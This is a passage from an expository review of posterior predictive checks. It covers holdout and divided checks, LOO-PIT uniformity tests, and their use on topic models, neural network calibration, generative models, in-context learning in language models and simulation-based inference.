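3. Test whether the $k$ p-values are uniform.

The last step is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of p-values below any level and the share expected if the model is correct. When the data are half as variable as the model assumes, about 82% of the p-values fall between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of 50%. Many p-values close to 0.5 are therefore evidence of a poor fit, even though any one of them would look ordinary.

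The divided check is calibrated in large samples if the number of folds, $k$, grows more slowly than the square root of the number of observations, $N$. For less regular models, the safe limit is $N^{2/5}$. With too many folds, each contains so few observations that even a correct model gives uneven p-values. If the model is wrong in a way that keeps the p-values uneven, the check's power approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Li and Huggins suggest about $N^{0.49}$ folds for regular models, or 64 folds of about 78 observations each when $N$ is 5,000.

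They tested this by fitting a Poisson distribution to counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402, using 1,000 simulated data sets of each size. With the mean as the test statistic, the ordinary check had almost no power, the single split check's power stayed at about 0.9, and the divided check's power approached 1 in large samples. When they used the average squared count instead, all three checks reliably detected the fault in large samples, so splitting the data was unnecessary with this better statistic.

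Real data gave a similar result. Li and Huggins used a geometric distribution to model how far delays exceeded 15 minutes among 327,346 flights that left New York City in 2013. The distribution's tail is too thin for these delays. They divided the flights into subsets of 500 to 5,000 and checked the model on each. With a statistic based on the average delay, the ordinary check never rejected the model, and the single split check rejected it about half the time. As the subsets grew, the divided check soon rejected it every time.

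### What does holding out data cost?

The most obvious cost is that the analyst has less data for fitting and less for testing. Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light show how much this can matter. Li and Huggins fitted a normal distribution and calculated two-sided p-values, which are low if the statistic is unusually large or unusually small:

| Test statistic | Ordinary check | Single split | Divided |
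|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
| Mean | 0.996 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | 0.000 | 0.239 |

The single split found a problem with the standard deviation that the ordinary check could not, probably because the few extremely low measurements made one half much more spread out than the other. But it missed the problem at the 95th percentile. The divided check found nothing, which is unsurprising with only about nine measurements in each of its seven folds.

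Splitting can reduce power in larger data sets too. In another simulation, Li and Huggins used a hierarchical model, which has parameters for each group and a distribution for how the groups vary. With eight observations per group, the split checks were much better at detecting that the group averages did not follow a normal distribution, but the ordinary check was better at detecting that observations varied too much within each group.

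An independent test of split checks was less favourable. *Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* (2026) simulated catalogues of 70 black-hole mergers in which the black holes' spins tended to be either aligned with their orbit or opposed to it. The study fitted a single bell curve to the tilt angles, which cannot represent two peaks, and tried several checks with four test statistics. Split checks were consistently the least informative, and with realistic measurement noise no method reliably found the fault. The most informative check compared the best estimates of each tilt from the signal alone, which don't depend on the bell curve, whereas the usual method draws tilts from a posterior that does. The study didn't try combining these estimates with a split.

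The p-value also depends on how the data are split. Calibration means that a correct model's p-values are uniform across repeated data sets and splits, but two analysts who split the same data differently can still get different p-values. The check also cannot use a test statistic that needs all the observations together. Moran and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that Bayarri and Berger's partial predictive check can waste less data, because it removes only a summary of the test data from the fit.

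For structured data, the analyst has to decide what to hold out. Li and Huggins checked two models of daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988, using the correlation between births on days up to 30 days apart. The more elaborate model included seasonal, weekday and day-of-year effects. It passed at many of these intervals when they held out days throughout the period, but failed at all of them when they fitted it to the first half and tested it on the second. An analyst could therefore use this model to fill gaps in the record, but should not use it to forecast births.

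Held-out checks are also harder when each case has its own hidden variables. A new document, for example, has its own mixture of topics, so the analyst can't reuse a mixture inferred from an old one. Moran and colleagues avoided this by splitting every document in half, but many kinds of data don't allow such a split. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* reports that simulating each new case from the hidden variables of an existing one gave non-uniform p-values in 500 data sets simulated from a correct factor model, because the replications left out the variation between cases. Drawing new hidden variables from the prior gave roughly uniform p-values, but that approach also tests the prior.

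Many machine-learning models use a single estimate of their parameters instead of a posterior distribution. The replicated data then don't reflect uncertainty about those parameters, so the check rejects correct models too often. For the normal mean with half the data held out, a 5% test would reject a correct model about 17% of the time. Holding out only a tenth of the data would reduce this to about 6%. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* therefore requires the held-out part to become very small relative to the fitting part as the data grow. If the analyst averages over a posterior, the two parts can be similar in size.

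A strong prior can also make the checks poorly calibrated. In the Poisson simulations, Li and Huggins gave the model a prior that placed the true value at its 95th percentile. They advise against the single check when the prior supplies 10% or more of the total information, and against the divided check when it supplies 1% or more. The threshold is lower for the divided check because combining many slightly biased p-values can produce clear evidence against the model.

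Computing time is a smaller problem. Li and Huggins estimate that a single check with an even split adds about half the work of the original fit, and a divided check adds about as much as the original fit. Both take far less computing time than recalibration.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out checks keep nearly all the data for fitting. For each observation $y_i$, the analyst fits the model to all the others, $y_{-i}$, and computes the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred:

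$$u_i = \Pr\left(\tilde{y}_i \le y_i \mid y_{-i}\right)$$

This calculation is the probability integral transform, so statisticians call the $u_i$ LOO-PIT values. If the model is right, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predictions are too narrow if too many values fall near the ends, and too wide if too many fall near the middle. As with leave-one-out scores, importance sampling usually makes it unnecessary to refit the model for every observation.

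Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, object that the holdout check fits the model to much less data, which may reduce its power. The results for Newcomb's data and the within-group fault support this concern. But their experiments did not include holdout or split checks, so they don't show that leave-one-out checks find more faults.

Leave-one-out checks have a different problem, which is that the $u_i$ are not independent. Take two observations from a normal distribution with known variance and a flat prior for the mean. The prediction for each observation is centred on the other, so one observation lies as far above its prediction as the other lies below, and $u_1 + u_2 = 1$ for every data set. Each value is uniform on its own, but their average is always $1/2$, whereas the average of two independent uniform values would vary.

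With more data, the values are dependent because all the predictions are based on almost the same observations and so share the same errors in the estimated parameters. Tesso and Vehtari show that, under standard conditions, the covariance between any two values shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and each value becomes uniform if the model is correct. The dependence matters most when the model has many effective parameters relative to the number of observations. Standard tests of uniformity reject too rarely because they assume the values are independent.

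Tesso and Vehtari deal with this by testing the values separately and combining the results. Their recommended test, POT-C, works as follows:

1. Sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with a Beta($i$, $n+1-i$) distribution, which it would follow if the values were independent and uniform, and compute a two-sided p-value $p^{(i)}$.
3. Convert each p-value and take the average:

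$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tan\left[\left(0.5 - p^{(i)}\right)\pi\right]$$

4. Compare $T$ with a standard Cauchy distribution to get a single p-value.

The conversion turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and one of 0.001 into 318, so a few very small p-values dominate the average. The Cauchy distribution is useful here because the average of Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value if the values are independent or all equal. For other kinds of dependence, the match is close only at the extreme end of the distribution, which is the part that matters for a test at the 5% level or below.

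A variant called PIET-C skips the sorting and gives each $u_i$ a p-value equal to twice its distance from the nearer end of the scale. Tesso and Vehtari checked whether the tests reject correct models at the right rate by simulating data from 50 groups and fitting a model with a flexible curve. The table gives the share of 5,000 simulations in which each test rejected the model at the 5% level. The last two columns are for standard tests that assume independence.

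| Curve components | Observations per group | PIET-C | POT-C | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 15 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

PIET-C's rejection rate stays close to 5% throughout. POT-C rejects too rarely when the model is complex relative to the amount of data, because its Beta distributions still assume independence.

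In simulations with 50 groups of five observations, the new tests were generally better at detecting heavy tails and skewness than two existing methods based on parameter values drawn from the posterior. PIET-C had a particularly large advantage with heavy tails. All the methods had trouble detecting when the real data had lighter tails than the model, and the power of the new tests fell to zero. This was almost inevitable for PIET-C, because it gives small p-values only when $u_i$ is near 0 or 1, and light tails produce fewer such values.

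Tesso and Vehtari recommend starting with a check that uses a single posterior draw and needs less computation, then using LOO-PIT if the model passes. They also provide a plot of the cumulative distribution of the $u_i$ that colours the parts contributing most to the test result, so the analyst gets some idea of where the predictions go wrong as well as a p-value.

### What can a calibrated check still miss?

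Any calibrated check can pass a wrong model if the test quantity has the same distribution under the model as in reality. Moran and colleagues give the extreme example of a constant statistic. A less obvious example is the maximum, because the largest values in large samples from quite different distributions can behave alike.

LOO-PIT values have a similar limitation. In the psychology study, the 90 appointments included runs of kept and missed ones. A model that assumes the appointments are independent predicts each one from the number kept among the other 89, regardless of their order. Rearranging the appointments would leave the collection of LOO-PIT values unchanged, so no test of their uniformity could detect the runs.

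The opposite problem is that a sensitive check on a large data set will reject a model for a fault that makes no practical difference. Suppose a model fixes the mean at 0 when it is really 0.01, and the standard deviation is 1. A 5% test of the mean rejects this model about 6% of the time with 1,000 held-out observations, 89% of the time with 100,000, and practically always with a million.

Li and Huggins faced this question when they fitted a better model to the flight delays, using the month, the day of the week and the distance flown. A plot showed that the model described the delays fairly well, apart from a tail that was somewhat too heavy. The ordinary check gave a p-value of 0.132, a single split with held-out flights from throughout the year gave 0.626, and the divided check gave 0.000. They conclude that the fault is fairly subtle and that whether to improve the model depends on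 its use. They also note that the single check's limited power can be an advantage, since small differences between a model and reality are almost inevitable. None of these p-values measures how many minutes the predictions are off by, which an airline planner would need to know.

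## What have the checks shown about neural networks, topic models and generative models?

Researchers have used predictive checks to find specific faults in topic models, neural networks and models of human choice, and more recently to decide whether to trust a generative model for a given task. They have rarely tested whether the number a check produces predicts how well the model will perform, and the clearest attempt was with language models.

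### Finding where a model fails

A topic model assumes that a topic uses its words in the same proportions in every document. Real topics may not behave this way. A topic about finance might favour "mortgage" in one article and "bonus" in another. Mimno and Blei (2011), in *Bayesian Checking for Topic Models*, proposed posterior predictive checks as a way to look for such faults. The software guide *bayesian checking* applies their method to a model with 50 topics fitted to the State of the Union addresses. The test quantity is the mutual information between words and documents, calculated separately for each topic $k$:

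$$\mathrm{MI}_k = \sum_{w,d} \frac{N_{wdk}}{N_k}\,\log\frac{N_{wdk}\,N_k}{N_{wk}\,N_{dk}}$$

Here $N_{wdk}$ is the number of times word $w$ in document $d$ is assigned to topic $k$, and the other counts are sums over the missing subscripts. The mutual information is zero when the word proportions are the same in every document.

The raw mutual information is hard to interpret without replicated data. Suppose a topic has only two words and appears in two documents, one using the words in the ratio 70 to 30 and the other 30 to 70. The mutual information is 0.082 whether each document contains 10 or 100 of these words. With 10, chance would produce a value that high more than a tenth of the time even if the true proportions were equal, but with 100 it almost never would. Because replicated data have the same amount of text, the analyst can use them to tell which values are surprising. The analyst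 can also see which topics to examine, since each topic gets a separate result.

Mutual information finds only the fault that the analyst thought to look for. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism Using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, let an algorithm choose the statistic. Their method considers a large family of smooth functions $f$ and finds the one whose average differs most between real data $Y$ and simulated data $Z$:

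$$\mathrm{MMD} = \max_f\left(\mathrm{E}[f(Y)] - \mathrm{E}[f(Z)]\right)$$

This maximum mean discrepancy is zero if the two distributions are the same. The function that attains the maximum, called the witness function, is high where the model produces too few points and low where it produces too many, so it shows where the model fits poorly. The analyst still has to decide what counts as similar by choosing a kernel, which measures how similar two points are and determines the family of functions.

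Lloyd and Ghahramani used the method to show how two kinds of neural network, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep belief networks, misrepresent the data they were trained on. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* later tuned the kernel to maximize the test's power and applied the test to generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. The discrepancy the test measures could be used to evaluate a finished generator or to replace the second network during training.

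Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, found a fault in a model of human judgement and then revised the model. They asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. Machine-learning models of such choices usually assume that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are present. The discrepancy was a scaled sum of squared differences between the number of people who chose each option and the number expected under the model.

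The model failed on both data sets, with p-values of 0.041 for questions designed to expose the fault and 0.0056 for random questions. In the worst-fitting pair of questions, adding a red fruit (strawberry) to the options made people more likely to choose the green one (kiwi), while adding a green fruit (pear) made them more likely to choose the red one (raspberry).

Corrêa and colleagues then let each option's similarity score shift from question to question, and the p-values rose to 0.254 and 0.518. The higher p-values alone are weak evidence for the new model, because a model with a separate shift for each option in each question can match almost any set of answers. The estimated size of the shifts is more convincing. Their standard deviation averaged 0.29 for the designed questions, compared with 0.049 when the researchers fitted the same model to simulated answers that obeyed the original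 assumption. Kruschke recommends this procedure of adding the suspected pattern to the model and estimating it.

They also checked whether a few unusual people could explain the result. They measured how improbable each of the 148 participants' answers were, and used the gap between the highest and lowest values as the test statistic. The p-value was 0.0315, but rose to 0.27 when they removed one outlier. Removing the most extreme person is bound to shrink this statistic, so the higher p-value is less reassuring than it looks.

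### When should a neural network be badly calibrated?

Researchers often evaluate a neural network's uncertainty by its calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. If its 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, the calibration error is large. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, argues that this measure is misleading when the network's parameters are also uncertain.

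The argument's example is a model in which all outcomes come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean $\theta$, which itself follows $N(0, 1)$. The model's prediction for any single outcome is therefore $N(0, 2)$, which puts half the probability below zero. If the true mean is 0.5, only 31% of outcomes will fall below zero, however many there are. The calibration error therefore stays above zero, even though a mean of 0.5 is quite likely under the model.

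The opposite mistake is also possible. If outcomes follow $N(0, 2)$, the calibration error is zero in the long run, even though the model is wrong because it assumes a variance of 1 for every possible $\theta$.

This happens because all the outcomes share one unknown $\theta$, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Gopal therefore uses calibration error as a test statistic. The analyst draws one set of parameters, simulates an outcome for every case, and computes the calibration error of the model's averaged predictions on these outcomes. Repeating this gives a reference distribution of the calibration errors expected if the model is correct. Gopal reports the p-value, which here is the share of the reference distribution below the observed error, and the "sharpness", which is the distance between the reference distribution's 5th and 95th percentiles. A model passes if its p-value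 is neither 0 nor 1, and the best of the passing models is the one with the narrowest reference distribution.

In one experiment, the networks learned a curve from data with a gap in the middle. One method was an ensemble of 50 networks. Another, MC dropout, randomly switches off parts of a single network to produce different predictions. The table gives the results for new data from inside the gap.

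| Method | p-value | Width of the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, new network drawn for each case | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Ensemble, one network drawn for the whole data set | 0.197 | 0.396 |
| MC dropout | 0.186 | 1.319 |

The first two rows use the same 50 networks. Drawing a new network for each case averages out the differences between networks, which is the same mistake as drawing new parameters for each of Newcomb's measurements. The simulated data sets then have nearly the same calibration error, and the error on the real data lies outside their range.

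Gopal also reexamined image classifiers from an earlier study, which had interpreted rising calibration error on corrupted images as a sign that the networks' uncertainty estimates were unreliable. On images with zoom blur, the error rose but stayed within the range predicted by the ensemble and MC dropout. With some other corruptions, such as shot noise, it fell outside that range. On several ordinary tabular datasets, MC dropout had the worst calibration error of all the methods but was the most likely to pass the check.

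The p-value and the width can rank models differently, and no rule specifies how much extra width is acceptable for a better p-value. The pass mark is also lenient, since running more simulations widens their range and more models pass. A proper score combines accuracy and confidence in one number, but scoring each outcome separately would not solve Gopal's problem. A model that treated the outcomes as independent draws from $N(0, 2)$ would make the same prediction for each outcome as the model with a shared $\theta$, so the two would get the same score.

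Scoring the joint prediction for all the outcomes does separate them. The table gives the average logarithmic score per outcome in a long series. Lower scores are better.

| True distribution of outcomes | Model with a shared, unknown mean | Model with independent outcomes from $N(0, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0.5, 1)$ | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| $N(0, 2)$ | 1.92 | 1.77 |

The better model scores better in both rows. The joint score equals the total score of a forecaster who predicts one outcome at a time and updates after each, so a model gets a better joint score if it learns the mean.

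Passing Gopal's check does not make a network's stated probabilities safe to use. If a doctor's classifier is wrong in 30% of the cases where its stated confidence is 90%, the doctor cannot rely on that figure, even if the network's uncertainty allowed for that possibility. Gopal accepts that low calibration error is still a reasonable goal. Later work also recognizes that predictions can share their errors, and Tesso and Vehtari's 2026 tests for leave-one-out predictions allow for a similar dependence.

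### Do generated data look like real data?

Many generative models produce data from hidden variables. In a variational autoencoder, for example, an encoder network estimates which hidden variables $z$ could have produced an observation $x$, and a decoder network turns hidden variables into data. Training assumes a simple prior for the hidden variables, usually a normal distribution. Decoding new hidden variables drawn from that prior often gives unrealistic data, because the hidden variables of real observations have a different distribution.

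Many current systems therefore train the model first and then learn the distribution that the hidden variables actually have. This is the aggregated posterior:

$$q_{\text{agg}}(z) = \int p(z \mid x)\,dP_0(x)$$

where $P_0$ is the true distribution of the data. The integral averages over observations. Each one has its own posterior distribution for its hidden variables, and the aggregated posterior mixes them all together. It isn't a distribution over the model's parameters.

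*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* tests whether this second way of generating data works. The analyst splits the data into three parts:

1. Fit the model to the training part.
2. Use the aggregation part to estimate the aggregated posterior. The simplest way is to pick one of its observations at random and draw hidden variables from that observation's posterior, repeating this for every new case.
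3. Turn these hidden variables into replicated data sets, and compare a test statistic with its value on the held-out part.

A first test used probabilistic principal component analysis, the factor model from the holdout experiments. The true hidden variables formed two clusters with an overall mean of 1.8 in each direction, but the model assumed a single normal distribution centred on zero. Data simulated from the prior almost always failed a check on the overall mean. Data simulated from the aggregated posterior gave approximately uniform p-values over 500 trials, so the wrong prior had no visible effect on this check. Using the aggregated posterior works when the signal is strong enough to infer the hidden variables from each observation, as it was in these simulations, where the noise was very small.

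The results for variational autoencoders were less consistent. The researchers compared two estimates of the aggregated posterior, one that reused the encoded observations and one that trained a diffusion model on them. A diffusion model generates data by gradually removing noise.

| Data | Test statistic | Reusing encoded observations | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pairs with heavy tails | Average logarithm of 1 plus the distance from zero | p-values pile up near 0 and 1 | The same |
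| Five clusters with heavy tails | The same | p-values not uniform | p-values not uniform |
| Daily returns of two US stock indices | Share of days on which both moved sharply in the same direction | Consistent with uniform | Not uniform |
| Handwritten digits | How strongly each image resembles its closest average digit | Consistent with uniform | Digits less recognisable |

Part of the pile-up may come from the check itself. In the simulated examples, the aggregation part was five times the size of the held-out part. Sampling error in the aggregation part alone would make a 5% test reject a perfect generator about 7% of the time, and errors in training the networks would add to this. Even so, the results were similar to those of models with more elaborate priors, and the researchers conclude that a simple prior followed by aggregation can do about as well.

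The check cannot reveal whether a model that reuses encoded observations is copying real data. If the encoder and decoder were exact inverses with no noise, every "new" data point would be a copy of a real one. The researchers note that the check is calibrated in this case despite a wrong prior, which is correct, since copies of real data have the right distribution. But anyone who wants new images, or synthetic records that protect people's privacy, would need to test separately for copying. The real-data experiments also formed their three parts by resampling with replacement, so the same observation could appear in more than one part.

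Image generators are usually scored with metrics such as the Fréchet inception distance, which compares real and generated images using features from a neural network. These metrics can rank generators, but they don't test whether the generated images are statistically consistent with real ones. The aggregated check does test this, but only for the chosen statistic. Because the researchers chose a different statistic for each kind of data, the check's p-values can't provide a general ranking.

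### Can a language model solve the task in its prompt?

People often teach a language model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. It doesn't always work. The 2023 language model Llama-2 7B could learn to label film reviews as positive or negative, but was close to guessing when it had to decide whether two medical questions meant the same thing. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) uses a predictive check to identify tasks that a model cannot solve.

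The method treats the language model as if it were a Bayesian model. The examples in the prompt are the observed data, and the model's output is a draw from a posterior predictive distribution. A language model provides no parameters $\theta$ to draw, so the method has the model continue the list of examples, adding each one it generates to the prompt before it generates the next. A long enough list contains about as much information as a value of $\theta$.

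The child's coin shows why this works. After two heads in ten flips, her model gives heads a probability of 3/12. If the model then generates a head, the probability of heads becomes 4/13, and if it generates a tail, 3/13. As the model generates more flips, this probability settles at a value that differs each time the process runs, and these values follow her Beta(3, 9) posterior distribution exactly.

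The check then works as follows:

1. Extend the $n$ examples in the prompt to $N$ by generating more.
2. With this longer prompt, generate a replicated set of examples.
3. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the replicated examples and of held-out real ones, given the longer prompt.
4. Repeat, and report how often the replicated value is at least as high as the real one.

Jesson and colleagues call the result the generative predictive p-value. A low value means that the real examples are less likely under the model than the examples it generates. They prove that, under standard conditions, this p-value would equal the posterior predictive p-value on held-out data if the model generated infinitely many examples. They leave the error from stopping early to future work, and it could be large. The language experiments used ten generated examples. For the child's coin, ten generated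 flips reproduce only 45% of the posterior variance of $\theta$, while 200 reproduce 94%.

A cheaper version skips the first step and uses only the original prompt. The researchers tested both:

- **Curves.** They trained a small model on data from polynomials and simple neural networks, then tested it on familiar kinds of curve and on more rapidly varying ones that it had not learned.
- **Language.** Llama-2 7B labelled film reviews and sorted news by topic, which it could do, and compared medical questions and judged whether one sentence implies another, which it could barely do.
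- **Images.** A model trained on photographs of house numbers completed tiny grey images of house numbers, handwritten digits and everyday objects.

The check predicted failure whenever the p-value was below a threshold. The full version did better than the baseline in all three settings at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, it was generally more accurate than the lower-compute version was at any threshold tested. The lower-compute version rejected fewer tasks that the model could solve, but accepted more that it couldn't.

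On polynomial curves, which the model had learned to handle, lower p-values from the full version also went with larger prediction errors. This is because a short prompt is compatible with many curves, and the real data look improbable under most of them. The version that needs less computation averages over those curves first, and its p-value showed no such relation. A system that declined to answer when the full version's p-value was below 0.1 would have avoided many of the worst predictions.

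This is good evidence that the p-value can carry useful information, but it doesn't measure ability directly. Suppose a model can't tell whether two questions match and gives each answer a probability of one half. The real answers and the ones it generates are then equally probable under the model, so a check on the answers alone would pass. The test quantity in these experiments also covers the words of the questions, which greatly outnumber the words of the answers. The low p-values for medical questions may partly reflect the model's poor predictions of medical text. With only two solvable and two unsolvable language tasks, it is hard to tell this apart from an inability to match the questions.

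The method also needs held-out examples with correct answers. With enough of them, a user could measure the model's error rate directly, as the researchers did to decide which tasks counted as solvable. The p-value is more useful when answers are open-ended and hard to mark as right or wrong.

Language models may not behave enough like Bayesian models for the method to apply. In a Bayesian model, generating more examples must not shift the prediction on average. The child's model satisfies this, since $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{13} + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{13} = \tfrac{1}{4}$. If a language model's predictions drift as its own output is added to the prompt, the extended prompts no longer represent draws from a posterior distribution. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) presents ways to stabilise these predictions, and finds that they improve the model's uncertainty estimates on question-answering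 benchmarks without making its answers less accurate. That would strengthen the basis for the p-value, but it does not show whether the p-value can predict which tasks today's much stronger models will fail.

### When the model is a simulator

In simulation-based inference, researchers can check a neural network's estimated posterior by simulating data from it and seeing whether the real observation looks typical of the simulated data. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, point out that a check can fail either because the simulator cannot produce the observation or because the network estimated the parameters badly.

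A wrong simulator and a poorly trained network can produce the same p-value. Suppose a simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a parameter that must lie between 0 and 10, and the observation is 15. Even perfect inference can only choose parameters just below 10, so the replicated values will lie around 10. If the parameter could go up to 20 but a poorly trained network still returned values just below 10, the replicated data and the p-value would be the same. The researcher would need a new simulator in the first case and better training of the network in the second.

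Further checks can separate the two causes. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking before any inference whether the observation falls within the range of the training simulations. If it does not, the simulator or its prior is probably wrong. Researchers can also test the network on simulated observations whose true parameters they know. Both faults can occur together, because networks tend to perform poorly on observations unlike those they were trained on.

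A successful check is also ambiguous, because the estimated posterior may still be wrong. Deistler and colleagues warn that an estimate "collapsed on the maximum-likelihood estimate might pass" perfectly. With the same noise and a very wide prior, the replicated values are centred on the observation whether the network returns the correct posterior or only the observed value, so the p-value is 0.5 in both cases. But the correct 95% interval for the parameter after an observation of 5 runs from about 3 to 7, while the collapsed estimate has no uncertainty.

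Coverage tests can detect the collapse. The researcher draws many parameters from the prior, simulates an observation from each, and counts how often the network's intervals contain the true parameter. If the estimate had collapsed, they would almost never contain it. But a network that ignores the observation and always returns the prior also passes these tests. And because the tests use only simulated observations, they cannot show whether the simulator matches reality, so researchers need both kinds of test.

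For some simulators, even the checks take too much computation. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) considers seismic tomography, which maps the ground from the travel times of seismic waves. Recalibrating a p-value would mean solving the wave equations again for many simulated data sets, and nearby measurements depend too strongly on each other to make good held-out data. The paper instead compares the ordinary posterior with the predictively oriented one, which stays spread out if a mixture of parameter values predicts better than any single value. In the case study, a visual comparison distinguished a correct model from models with the sensors in the wrong places.

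### Faults, scores and decisions

Some researchers use the check as a rule for accepting a model. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits models to the behaviour of people and language models, then simulates 2,000 replicated data sets for each group. It examines three statistics, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how often participants chose to work, how often they switched and how much they earned. A model reproduces a statistic if more than 97.5% of the replicated group averages lie within 0.05 of the real average, and fails if fewer than 2.5% do; otherwise the result is undecided.

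Unlike a p-value, this rule ignores differences too small to matter. But it counts how many replicated values fall close to one observed value, so it favours models that understate variation, as the expected loss of draws does. If a correct model's replicated averages are centred on the observed average with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 90% are close enough, and the result is "undecided". If an overconfident model's averages are centred 0.02 away with a standard deviation of 0.01, 99.9% are close enough and the model passes, although the observed average lies two standard deviations from its centre. The study limited the harm by applying the rule only to models that had already won a comparison.

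The studies differ in what they used the checks for and in whether they compared the results with anything else:

| Study | Use of the check | Did the number predict anything useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd and Ghahramani | Finding faults | Not its purpose; the witness function located the misfit |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Finding a fault and revising the model | Not its purpose; the revised model measured the fault |
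| Gopal | Comparing networks by p-value, width and number of checks passed | No separate test of usefulness |
| *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* | Comparing ways to generate data | Agreed with the look of the digits, but no separate numerical test |
| Jesson and colleagues | Deciding whether to rely on a model | Yes, for failure on a task and, in one setting, the size of errors |
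| *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* | Accepting or rejecting a fitted model | No separate test of usefulness |

Jesson and colleagues' p-value predicted model failure better than chance. Zafar and Nicholls had some success using a p-value to choose a learning rate. Both groups set a threshold for one kind of model and tested it against labelled answers, which showed whether it worked for that use. Neither result supports ranking different models by their p-values.
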